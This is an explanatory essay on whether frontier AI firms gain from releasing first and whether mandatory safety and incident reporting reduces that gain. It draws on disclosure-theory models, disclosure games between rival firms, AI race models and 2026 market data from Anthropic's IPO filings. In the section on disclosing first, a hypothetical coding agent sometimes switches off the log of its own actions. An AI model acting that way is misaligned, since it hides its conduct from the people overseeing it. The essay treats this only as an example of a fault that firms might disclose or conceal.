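# Early-mover advantage among frontier AI firms, and whether mandatory reporting can reduce it

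## Why releasing first can pay and disclosing first can cost

Early-mover advantage is the lasting gain in customers, revenue, data or capability that a firm gets from releasing a product before its rivals. Business scholars have argued about it since at least the 1980s, over products as different as disposable nappies and mobile phone networks. The same argument now applies to frontier AI firms, which train models that are among the most capable at the time. These firms race each other to release, and they are also the first to learn of problems with their own models, such as a failed test or a released model doing something nobody had authorised.

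Outsiders get such knowledge through a few standard kinds of report. A safety report, which many developers call a system card or model card, is a developer's published description of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. An incident report describes a specific event in which a model caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. Some reporting schemes also collect near misses, which are events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. A reporting mandate is a legal duty to give specified information to a regulator or the public. It may include a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some penalties if it reports promptly and candidly.

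A firm can be the first to release a model, which should benefit it, or the first to disclose a safety problem while its rivals keep quiet about theirs, which should put it at a disadvantage. Mandatory reporting directly affects only disclosure. Whether it also changes what a firm gains from releasing early depends on how release and disclosure are connected.

### What a firm gains by releasing first

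The standard account comes from Lieberman and Montgomery's review *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), which identified three main sources of advantage. A pioneer can build a technical lead by moving down the learning curve sooner or winning a patent race. It can buy scarce inputs before anyone else wants them. It also benefits when its customers face switching costs, the money and trouble of moving to a later entrant's product. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* (2010) added network effects, which arise when buyers prefer the product that other people already use.

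Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, identify similar advantages in the market for AI models. Users' prompts and corrections give a developer data for improving its model, and a better model draws more users. A laboratory with better internal models can use them to help program the next one. Customers find it inconvenient to replace an assistant that has learned their habits and become part of their daily work. Training costs at the frontier also rise so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers, which favours established ones. The data loop is perhaps the least certain of these advantages because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, it may be weak where rivals can obtain the same data or where learning soon levels off.

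Moving first does not guarantee an advantage. In a later handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery complained that writers on the subject sometimes treat the advantage as "a birthright in effect". Followers have advantages too, since they can copy the pioneer's research, let the pioneer pay to teach buyers what the product is for, and enter once a standard design has emerged. Lieberman also doubts two of the classic sources of early-mover advantage, because buying up scarce inputs seldom yields a large advantage in practice and a technical lead is hard to hold where technology changes quickly.

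Most of the evidence supports sceptics of first-mover advantage. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* summarises the main results. Golder and Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and been forgotten, so researchers' samples of "pioneers" included many followers. VanderWerf and Mahon showed in 1997 that studies were far more likely to find an advantage if they measured success by market share. After setting aside market share and several other doubtful design choices, VanderWerf and Mahon found no advantage. Boulding and Christen reported in 2003 that being first lowers long-run profits on average across industries. A 2016 study of European mobile operators found that pioneers of 2G networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit once 3G arrived.

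That last result poses a difficulty for frontier AI, where new generations of models follow quickly. A second difficulty is that a firm with unusually good researchers will tend both to release early and to do well, so its success does not prove that releasing early helped. The same caution applies to any claim that a reporting rule has reduced the leader's advantage, since that advantage may have shrunk for other reasons.

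### What a firm loses by disclosing first

Suppose a developer discovers that its coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on a user's computer, sometimes switches off the log of its actions. Two rivals train similar agents by similar methods and very probably have the same fault. If the developer publishes its finding, customers comparing the three products will see a known defect only in the developer's, and legislators who want to hold a hearing will know of only one company to summon. The developer may also have to stop sales for some weeks while it fixes the fault.

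Together, these losses are the cost of disclosing first, meaning what a firm loses by publishing a safety problem while its rivals stay silent about theirs. Part of this is proprietary cost, which arises because rivals can use the published information. If the developer explains which training step caused the fault, its rivals can skip weeks of diagnosing it themselves.

Compliance cost covers the staff, legal and delay costs of meeting a reporting mandate. It is separate from the loss a firm suffers by disclosing alone, because a firm incurs it even if every rival reports at the same time. A mandate may reduce the loss from disclosing alone, but it can only add to compliance cost.

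The first company to release will often also be the first with a failure to disclose. It has more users for longer, so it tends to encounter new failures before its followers do, and it must decide alone whether to disclose them. But a follower that tests more thoroughly may find a fault that the leader has been shipping for months.

### Why silence should unravel, and why it often does not

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each made a version of the argument that firms need no mandate to disclose. In the process they described, called unravelling, buyers read silence as bad news, so one firm after another chooses to disclose.

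Suppose the safety quality of firms' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect a model to be worth. If no firm publishes its results, buyers value every model at the average, 50. A firm at 80 then gains 30 by publishing, and every other firm above 50 also gains something. Once those firms publish, the rest lie between 0 and 50, and buyers value their models at 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing, and when they do, buyers value the remaining models at 12.5. The cut-off keeps halving until only a firm at 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

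Grossman shows that buyers don't need to experience the rounds. In his example, a seller offers boxes that can each hold from 0 to 100 apples. He may withhold information but may not lie. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. This reasoning works even if the seller is a monopolist and the buyers have never dealt with him before.

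Milgrom proves the point with an argument about averages. A salesman can always disclose everything he knows, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer thinking worse of the product than the full facts would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low, whatever the product's quality. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so his estimates can be too high at some levels of quality only if they are too low at others. Since they are never too low, they must match the facts at every level, and the buyer learns everything that matters to the purchase.

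Frontier AI does not meet the assumptions of this argument. If it did, mandatory reporting would change almost nothing. What mandatory reporting could achieve depends on how those assumptions fail.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) assumes that disclosure costs a firm a fixed amount c, for instance because competitors exploit what they read. A firm of quality q therefore receives q − c if it discloses. If all firms below some cut-off t stay silent, buyers value them at t/2. A firm at the cut-off must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. Every firm below 2c stays silent, so if c = 20, all firms below 40 do.

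| Round | Firms above this level disclose if disclosure is free | Firms above this level disclose if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 25 | 55 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| Limit | 0 | 40 |

At c = 50 the cut-off reaches 100, so no firm discloses. A moderate cost therefore greatly reduces disclosure, and it protects the worst firms most. With c = 20, for example, buyers value a firm of quality 5 at 20.

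In this example, a mandate would force the 40 per cent of firms that stay silent to pay 20 each to disclose. A firm of quality 30 would end up with 10 instead of 20. Buyers were already paying a fair price on average, so by this calculation the mandate wastes money. But the calculation leaves out anything buyers or rivals could do with the disclosed facts, and it assumes the cost stays at 20 however many firms disclose. If part of that cost comes from being the only firm to disclose, a mandate will lower it.

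*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) shows that the unravelling can stop even when disclosure costs nothing. In its model, buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm disliked its test result or never ran the test, so firms with bad results can hide among those with none. If one firm in nine has no results, informed firms below 25 stay silent. If one in four has none, the cut-off rises to about 33. Milgrom had seen this problem, and his proof assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An outsider can hardly verify that for a frontier model, because the developer alone decides which tests to run. If a mandate covers only what a firm knows, the firm may also prefer not to find out, so a duty to report can reduce testing unless it comes with a duty to test.

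A separate problem is that buyers cannot verify a developer's claim that its model is safe. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with unverifiable claims such as a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. He says a seller who cannot prove quality can offer a warranty, promising to pay if the product breaks down, and that buyers will distrust a seller who promises less than full compensation. An AI developer could likewise accept liability for whatever its models damage. This would probably work for an invoicing error, but it could not work for a loss larger than the developer's assets, and it works badly where the user's own conduct helped to cause the harm.

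Buyers also have limited attention and may not absorb everything in a very long safety report. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the salesman has many pieces of data but the buyer can absorb only a few, so the salesman reports the few most favourable. Lastly, buyers penalise silence only about dangers that threaten them. If the harm would fall on strangers, as when a customer uses an AI model to carry out a cyberattack, the customer has little reason to pay less for a model whose maker says nothing about that danger, so unravelling does not begin.

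### Two firms and a fault they share

The models above mostly describe one seller and its buyers, but the disadvantage of disclosing first arises between rivals, as in this simple game. Firms A and B each know of a similar fault in their models. If both conceal it, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one discloses, it loses customers and time and gets −3, while its rival gains some of those customers, learns from the disclosure, and gets +4. If both disclose, neither looks worse than the other, each learns from the other's account, and buyers trust the industry a little more, so each gets +2. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

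| | B conceals | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **A conceals** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +4, B: −3 |
| **A discloses** | A: −3, B: +4 | A: +2, B: +2 |

If B conceals, A gets 0 by concealing and −3 by disclosing. If B discloses, A gets 4 by concealing and 2 by disclosing. A does better by concealing whatever B does, so concealing is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B. Both therefore conceal and get 0, although both would do better if both disclosed.

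If the law punishes concealment, a silent firm faces an expected penalty F, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of detection. Against a silent rival, disclosing is better when −3 exceeds −F, so F must be above 3. Against a rival that discloses, it is better when 2 exceeds 4 − F, so F must be above 2. An expected penalty above 3 therefore makes disclosure dominant. With one below 2, firms still stay silent but sometimes pay fines.

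When the expected penalty F is between 2 and 3, both firms disclosing and both firms concealing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If F is 2.5, a firm should disclose if it thinks the chance that its rival will disclose is better than even. If F is 2.9, the chance only needs to be better than one in ten. In this range, a common deadline or a regulator known for treating firms alike may encourage disclosure as much as a bigger fine would. The expected penalty also does not have to be the same for both firms. If one faces a penalty above 3, it will disclose regardless of what its rival does, and a penalty above 2 is then enough to make the other disclose.

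The less likely the authorities are to detect concealment, the larger the fine must be to make disclosure dominant. If they catch half of all concealment, the fine must exceed 6, and a fine between 4 and 6 leaves two equilibria. If they catch one case in ten, the fine must exceed 30, with two equilibria between 20 and 30. A fine of 30 is seven and a half times what a silent firm gains when only its rival discloses, and legislatures seldom set fines on that scale. Where they do not, whistleblowers, inspectors and outside auditors matter more than the size of the fine, because they raise the odds of detection.

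A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of disclosing, whereas a fine penalises firms that don't disclose. Suppose this protection is worth one point to every firm that discloses. Lone disclosure then yields −2 and joint disclosure +3, and both thresholds fall by one. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine needed to make disclosure dominant drops from 30 to 20.

Firms that face this choice repeatedly might keep disclosing without a law if each threatens to stop for good once it catches the other concealing. A firm that conceals gets 4 once and 0 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round, so the threat works if the firm values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Rivals in a race may not be so patient. The threat also assumes that each firm can see what the other hides, which was the original difficulty.

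### Spillovers and the argument for a mandate

The +4 in the game is a spillover, a benefit or harm that one firm's disclosure brings to others. If only A discloses, the two firms together gain 1 (4 minus 3), but A stays silent because the gain goes to B. In *Forcing Firms to Talk*, Admati and Pfleiderer (2000) use this kind of mismatch to argue for mandatory disclosure in financial markets. Companies' fortunes move together, so one company's accounts help investors value the others. The company pays the whole cost of preparing its accounts but gets only part of the benefit, so without a mandate firms will often disclose too little.

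The argument applies fairly well to AI because frontier models resemble one another. Choi and colleagues assume that one firm's product is more likely to be unsafe if its rival's is, because today's systems share common foundations. A fault in one model is then evidence about the others. As a simplified example, suppose an incident report sets the firm that files it back by 3 units, but benefits that firm and each of four competitors by 1. The industry gains 2 units overall, not counting the benefit to the public, but the reporting firm loses 2.

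However, Admati and Pfleiderer themselves concluded that requiring a minimum level of precision improves welfare only in some cases, since a rule can force firms to disclose information that costs more than it is worth. Spillovers can also be harmful, because a precise description of how someone got past a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as competitors. And if rivals get every lesson for free, each developer has less reason to pay for testing.

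Whether disclosing first hurts a developer depends largely on who reads its reports. Competitors learn nothing from a report that only the regulator sees, and the developer avoids public embarrassment. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that details of how a developer builds and deploys its models go only to government, while accounts of risks, harms (including near misses) and safeguards also go to other developers and independent experts. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in where the line between these categories falls, but they acknowledge that it is hard to draw, since a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a capability.

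Kolt and colleagues also propose reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute reports would receive them. In the game, a firm that concealed while its rival disclosed would still win customers from that rival, but it would no longer learn from the rival's report. If that learning accounts for more than 2 of the firm's 4 points, concealing now yields less than 2, and joint disclosure becomes an equilibrium without a fine. Joint silence also remains an equilibrium, because the first firm to disclose still faces −3. Reciprocity therefore helps to sustain joint disclosure, but to start it, one firm has to go first or the law has to make all firms disclose at once.

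### Four routes from a mandate to the leader's advantage

A mandate could affect early-mover advantage by removing the penalty for disclosing alone. When every firm must report, reporting no longer singles a firm out, and in the game each firm's payoff rises from 0 to +2. Because both gain equally, they disclose more but the leader keeps its lead. The result differs if the duty reaches firms at different times. A leader that must report its failures before its followers have released anything, and so have anything to report, bears the penalty alone for as long as its lead lasts. If a mandate does remove the penalty for disclosing alone in practice, customers and investors should punish a firm less for a problem it had to report along with its rivals than for one it disclosed voluntarily.

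Reports can also erode the leader's technical lead by teaching followers, who can read what went wrong and save time by avoiding the same mistake. The strength of this effect depends on how detailed the reports are and whether competitors can see them. Followers would probably change their methods after a disclosure, and leaders would probably object most to disclosing technical details. Leaders might also experiment less, which would be a bad tradeoff if the experiments were safety tests.

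A mandatory delay between reporting a model and releasing it preserves the leader's head start if every firm waits equally long, but may shorten it if followers wait less. Suppose the leader has a model ready in January and the follower in April, and the law requires a two-month wait. The models come out in March and June, so the gap is still three months. If the regulator needs only one month for the follower's model because it has already seen something similar, the gap shrinks to two months. If only the leader's model is capable enough to fall under the rule, the follower releases in April and the gap is one month. A narrower gap also weakens the motive to rush, since in Choi and colleagues' model of release timing a larger first-mover advantage makes premature release more likely.

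Compliance costs, by contrast, can strengthen the leader because many of them are fixed. A firm of any size needs a lawyer, a reporting system and someone to deal with the regulator. An annual bill of $2 million is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion, but 4 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller firm may leave the market or never enter it. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by setting a threshold for reporting. President Biden's executive order on AI spared small developers in this way. Kolt and colleagues record that its main reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. However, a firm just below a threshold has a reason to stay there, and the smallest firms above it, which are best placed to challenge the leader, get no relief.

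## How long a lead lasts in the frontier AI market

A frontier AI firm can lead in model capability or in revenue. Capability leads have tended to be brief, but a revenue lead could last longer if customers are slow to switch. Evidence on revenue leads became much better in October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts for the first time as it prepared to go public.

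### The technical lead

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed in front for long. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality in the third quarter of 2026 and that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the company back in first place. But thezvi is confident of that lead only until OpenAI's next models arrive. These are judgements rather than measurements, and a small difference between two models may not matter to customers.

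Because leads are so short, a developer that stops selling its best model for three weeks to fix a fault may lose its lead to a rival.

Cheaper models are also close behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The newspaper also reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A four-month gap in test scores may mean a longer gap in practical work, because developers can train a model with the tests in mind.

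Prices suggest that the gap is also narrow in practice. A firm with a secure lead could keep its prices up, but Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic took 20 per cent off its Opus models in September. According to the research firm Morningstar, the price of processing a given amount of text fell 97 per cent from its level at the end of 2024, though some of that fall reflects cheaper computing rather than competition.

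### Users and revenue

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several months before Anthropic released Claude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The early mover has thus kept a very large consumer audience through changes in the technical lead. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) lists this consumer business and accelerating revenue as the two advantages OpenAI may have over Anthropic.

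Anthropic, a latecomer to chatbots, grew by a different route. It released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, in the first quarter of 2025, when the whole company's quarterly revenue was $376 million. By the second quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue was $11.6 billion, about 30 times as much, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). This growth is hard to reconcile with a strong general advantage for whoever released the first chatbot. But Claude Code was an early leader in automated programming, so Anthropic's success somewhat supports the idea that moving early into a new use is an advantage.

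The accounts also show what happened when competition in programming tools increased. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, left out the third-quarter results. The company added them a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The growth rates below come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*, and the last column is calculated from them.

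| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets larger, but here the amount of new revenue also fell. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites a calculation by Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, that monthly growth dropped from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September.

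According to thezvi, the slowdown came mainly from the relative quality of the models, as users disliked several successive versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, has risen tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times. However, GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, so it may help explain that month's 4 per cent but not a slowdown in July or August.

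There are other possible explanations. Hindustan Times also reports that Meta and Microsoft, two very large customers, have been steering staff towards their own tools, and that companies of all kinds have begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI. Anthropic mentions seasonal effects. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) leaves the cause open but suggests that demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation.

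Price cuts directly explain little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic put the effect of lower prices and contractual discounts at about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth from 47 to about 52 per cent, still far below 144.

The fourth quarter may be a better test of whether customers follow quality, because Claude Opus 5.5 will have been on sale throughout it. thezvi expects growth to recover then. A recovery would be consistent with this, but growth would also recover in the autumn if the slowdown was seasonal.

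### Whether customers stay

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, so the group is now spending about nine times as much. It is weak evidence of loyalty, because it gives little indication of how many customers left. If ten customers each spend $1, nine leave and the tenth raises its spending to $90, net revenue retention is 900 per cent. Anthropic's customers may also have increased their spending on OpenAI just as fast.

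Anthropic's sales terms make it fairly easy for customers to leave. The Irish Times reports that 83 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges rather than regular subscriptions. According to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September, and many customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time. A safety disclosure that worried two or three of the largest buyers could therefore reduce revenue within weeks.

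Few customers stay with a particular model for long. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that models released in the six months to September brought in over 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) concludes that new models seem to trigger growth. Most of these customers may be switching from an old Claude model to a new one, which does not reduce Anthropic's market share. Still, it means that buyers reconsider which model to use at least twice a year, and each time a rival has a chance to win them.

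The best direct evidence on loyalty comes from *State of AI*, a study that OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in December 2025. OpenRouter lets software developers use many companies' models through one account, so switching is very easy. The study grouped users by the month they first used a model and counted how many still used it in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, a much higher share than in the groups that joined afterwards.

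The researchers think people build their work around the first model they find that can do their task, then stop looking. If so, the first firm whose model is good enough for a task gains the advantage, and an earlier but weaker release gains nothing. But people who adopt a model in its first month may have been waiting for that model, and would have stayed longer whichever firm released first. Andreessen Horowitz is also an investor in OpenRouter, and both benefit if people believe the market for models is large and varied.

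Data from Vercel, another platform for developers, point to both fast switching and some loyalty. Open models handled 13 per cent of its text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, according to Yeni Şafak. Developers seem to have moved large volumes of cheap work to open models while continuing to pay Anthropic for harder tasks. Neither platform's data represent customers such as banks and hospitals, where a change of supplier may need legal and security reviews.

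Anthropic is trying to make it harder for customers to leave. Financial Express reports that more than half of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30 per cent at the end of 2025. To leave, these customers would have to replace both. How much this deters them from switching will become clear only when a rival has a better model for long enough to tempt them.

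### Why a lead of a few months could still matter

A short lead could have lasting effects if a firm uses it to obtain something its rivals cannot easily get later. The most visible candidate is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than it could serve, and it links its recent efficiency to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A firm with two very good quarters can persuade suppliers to reserve capacity for it, making that capacity unavailable to others for years.

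Buying compute late is expensive. In its third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the company attributed the loss primarily to compute bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts. Lieberman doubted that buying up scarce inputs often gives a large advantage, but advanced chips may be an exception while the shortage lasts.

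Long contracts also carry risk. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion. Asianet Newsable reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Some commitments are flexible. For example, Anthropic can leave a deal to rent chips from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month from early 2027, with 90 days' notice. But most of its revenue could fall faster than that, because customers pay by use. A firm in this position has an unusually strong reason to avoid any delay in releasing its next model, including one caused by its own safety findings.

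Revenue also pays for research. Serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. High sales can therefore finance the next technical lead, although a rival with rich investors or another profitable business can spend as much without ever having had a lead.

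Usage data look less important. Google and Anthropic have each overtaken OpenAI at times despite ChatGPT's enormous audience, which would be unlikely if the data loop that Choi and colleagues describe were strong. The loop may be stronger in narrow fields such as programming, where records of users accepting or rejecting a tool's suggestions probably do more to improve the tool than a far larger number of casual conversations would.

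AI that speeds up AI research could in principle matter more than either. According to Financial Express, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to improve their successors. A small lead could then grow, as each model helps its maker finish the next one sooner. But code is only part of research, and a model that writes nine-tenths of the code does not make research ten times faster. Rivals also use the same method. According to thezvi, Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, although Claude was by then writing most of its code.

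A firm gets this last benefit from having a better model in-house, whether or not it has released the model. A mandate that applies only at release would not reduce the benefit, and might increase it if the firm kept using the model privately while customers waited.

### Three models of the race

Economists and philosophers have studied how rivals behave when being first is valuable and haste is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and disaster is more likely the less safety the winner has kept. Surprisingly, in this model the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

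In an example with two teams, each team has a random capability between 0 and 2 and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. At a safety level of 0.9, the winner has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise, so a rival's victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose full safety and each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55 per cent, but only nine-tenths of those wins would be safe. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.49, so it has no reason to cut safety.

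If both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3 and the leader keeps full safety, the other can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.7. The leader must then cut its safety too, and the follower can cut again. This stops only when the follower's safety reaches zero and the leader's is 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Averaged over the random gaps possible between the teams, the risk is about 42 per cent, compared with zero when neither team knew anything.

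The leader's safety level also depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. If each regarded a rival's safe victory as half as good as its own, the leader in this example could keep a safety level of 0.6. Armstrong and his co-authors also find that adding more teams can increase the danger.

Choi and colleagues study two firms that sell products over two periods. Each firm may release its model in the first period or wait and test it privately. If a model turns out to be unsafe, its maker pays for part of the damage and withdraws it. A firm that releases early wins a larger share of the later market. Early release also shows whether the model is safe, and because the two firms' models are alike, the rival learns something about the safety of its own.

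A simplified example, with figures that are not from the paper, shows how this can produce either a race or its opposite. In it, two models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 70 per cent chance that they are safe. A safe model earns its maker 4 in each period on the market, and an unsafe one costs it 10 before it is withdrawn. An early release therefore loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10).

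Suppose private testing is perfect and a firm that releases alone takes 1 from its rival's earnings in the second period. If both firms wait, each expects to earn 2.8. If only one releases early, it expects 3.3 and its rival expects 2.1. If both release early, each expects 2.6. Each firm therefore expects more from releasing early whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both waited.

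If testing is useless and the early firm takes only 0.1 from its rival, each firm would instead prefer that the other release first. A firm that releases alone expects a payoff of 2.67, while the rival that waits and watches expects 2.73. If both wait, neither learns anything and both get nothing.

In the full model, Choi and colleagues find that firms race at lower levels of risk. As the risk rises, firms begin to wait for each other, and at still higher levels nobody releases early. In some cases both racing and waiting are equilibria, so a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to. The remedies they discuss include making firms liable for more of the harm they cause, reducing the first-mover advantage, and regulating releases directly according to risk.

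In the model, everyone learns from an early release, but in practice a rival learns about a failure only if it is spectacular or the developer describes it. Mandatory public incident reports would therefore bring the market closer to the model and make waiting more attractive to followers. That would slow a race, but it could also discourage useful early trials if testing before release is poor.

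*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary preprint that has not passed peer review, examines when firms release AI models. In its analysis, a model improves with development time, at a diminishing rate, and becomes safer as it improves. The first of two firms to release gets a fixed market share of more than half, however short its lead. The earliest a firm will release is the date when leading is worth as much as following later with a better model.

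In Qi's example, quality improves at a rate of one per year, so after t years it is 1 − e⁻ᵗ. A firm with no rival that discounted future profits at 10 per cent a year would release after 2.40 years. With a rival, the formulas give these results.

| First firm's share of the market | Release date in years | Quality at release (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 |
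| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Even a tiny advantage brings the release forward by almost nine months. However, the preprint is inconsistent about when the second firm releases. Its main result has both firms releasing at the early date, but the formula behind that date assumes the second firm waits until 2.40.

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse. Development stops when a firm announces that its model is ready, much as a drug company cannot change a drug while the regulator reviews it. Firms would supposedly announce earlier to keep the same release date. If the first firm gets a 60 per cent share and the wait is three months, quality would fall from 0.51 to 0.37.

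This claim does not seem to follow from the stated assumptions. Making both firms wait equally long reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same proportion, so the two are still equal at 0.72 years. Both firms would have the same incentives to announce as before, and the model would come out three months later at the same quality. The claim is therefore weak evidence against a reporting rule with a waiting period, though a wait could do harm if it kept a developer from correcting faults. Qi's case for a minimum quality standard is simpler, since no firm can gain by releasing its model before it meets the standard.

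### Which assumptions fit the market

A fixed reward for being first fits the market data badly. Anthropic entered after OpenAI and still grew enormously, its newest models earn most of its revenue, and its growth slowed while a rival's product was becoming more popular. Customers appear to care much more about current quality and price than about which model came out first. The OpenRouter figures suggest a modest exception for the first model that can do a given task. Choi and colleagues' account, in which the early-mover advantage can be large or small, fits this evidence better than Qi's, in which a follower with a far better model still gets the smaller share.

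"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong et al.) assumes that the winner takes everything. Sales so far give little support to this assumption, which would become realistic only if AI-assisted research let one developer get far ahead of the rest. The paper's other main assumption, that competitors know where they stand, already largely holds, because public tests rank new models within days. The gaps between competitors are also small, which is the dangerous case in the paper's model.

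Firms may race even if the reward is smaller than they think, and some evidence suggests that they do. According to Qi, Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved staff and money from planned products to the response. In September 2026 Anthropic considered releasing a new model to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra, according to three unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the whole industry to slow down.

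In both cases, the reaction seems to have been prompted by news of a rival's capabilities rather than its safety problems. Requiring developers to publish the capabilities of their unreleased models could provoke more such reactions, whereas reports of faults would give competitors a reason to check their own models first. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by collecting capability results confidentially.

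## Voluntary safety reports and promises that depend on competitors

Before the first reporting laws, frontier AI firms decided for themselves what to publish about the dangers of their models. Their record since 2023 gives some idea of how much competing firms disclose when the law doesn't require it.

### What firms promised to publish

A developer normally publishes its safety report when it releases a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists what a good report would contain: the risks the developer considered, the results of its pre-release tests, its safeguards and the evidence that they work, and the names of any outside testers. The report would also state the developer's risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would add protections or hold the model back.

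Most reports fall short of this. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results but seldom give enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer it was trained on.

In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publish reports of this kind for significant new models, but only for those more powerful than the best then available. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. In these documents a developer explains which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised to disclose how they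 applied the frameworks, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each firm could therefore judge for itself when its proprietary cost was too high.

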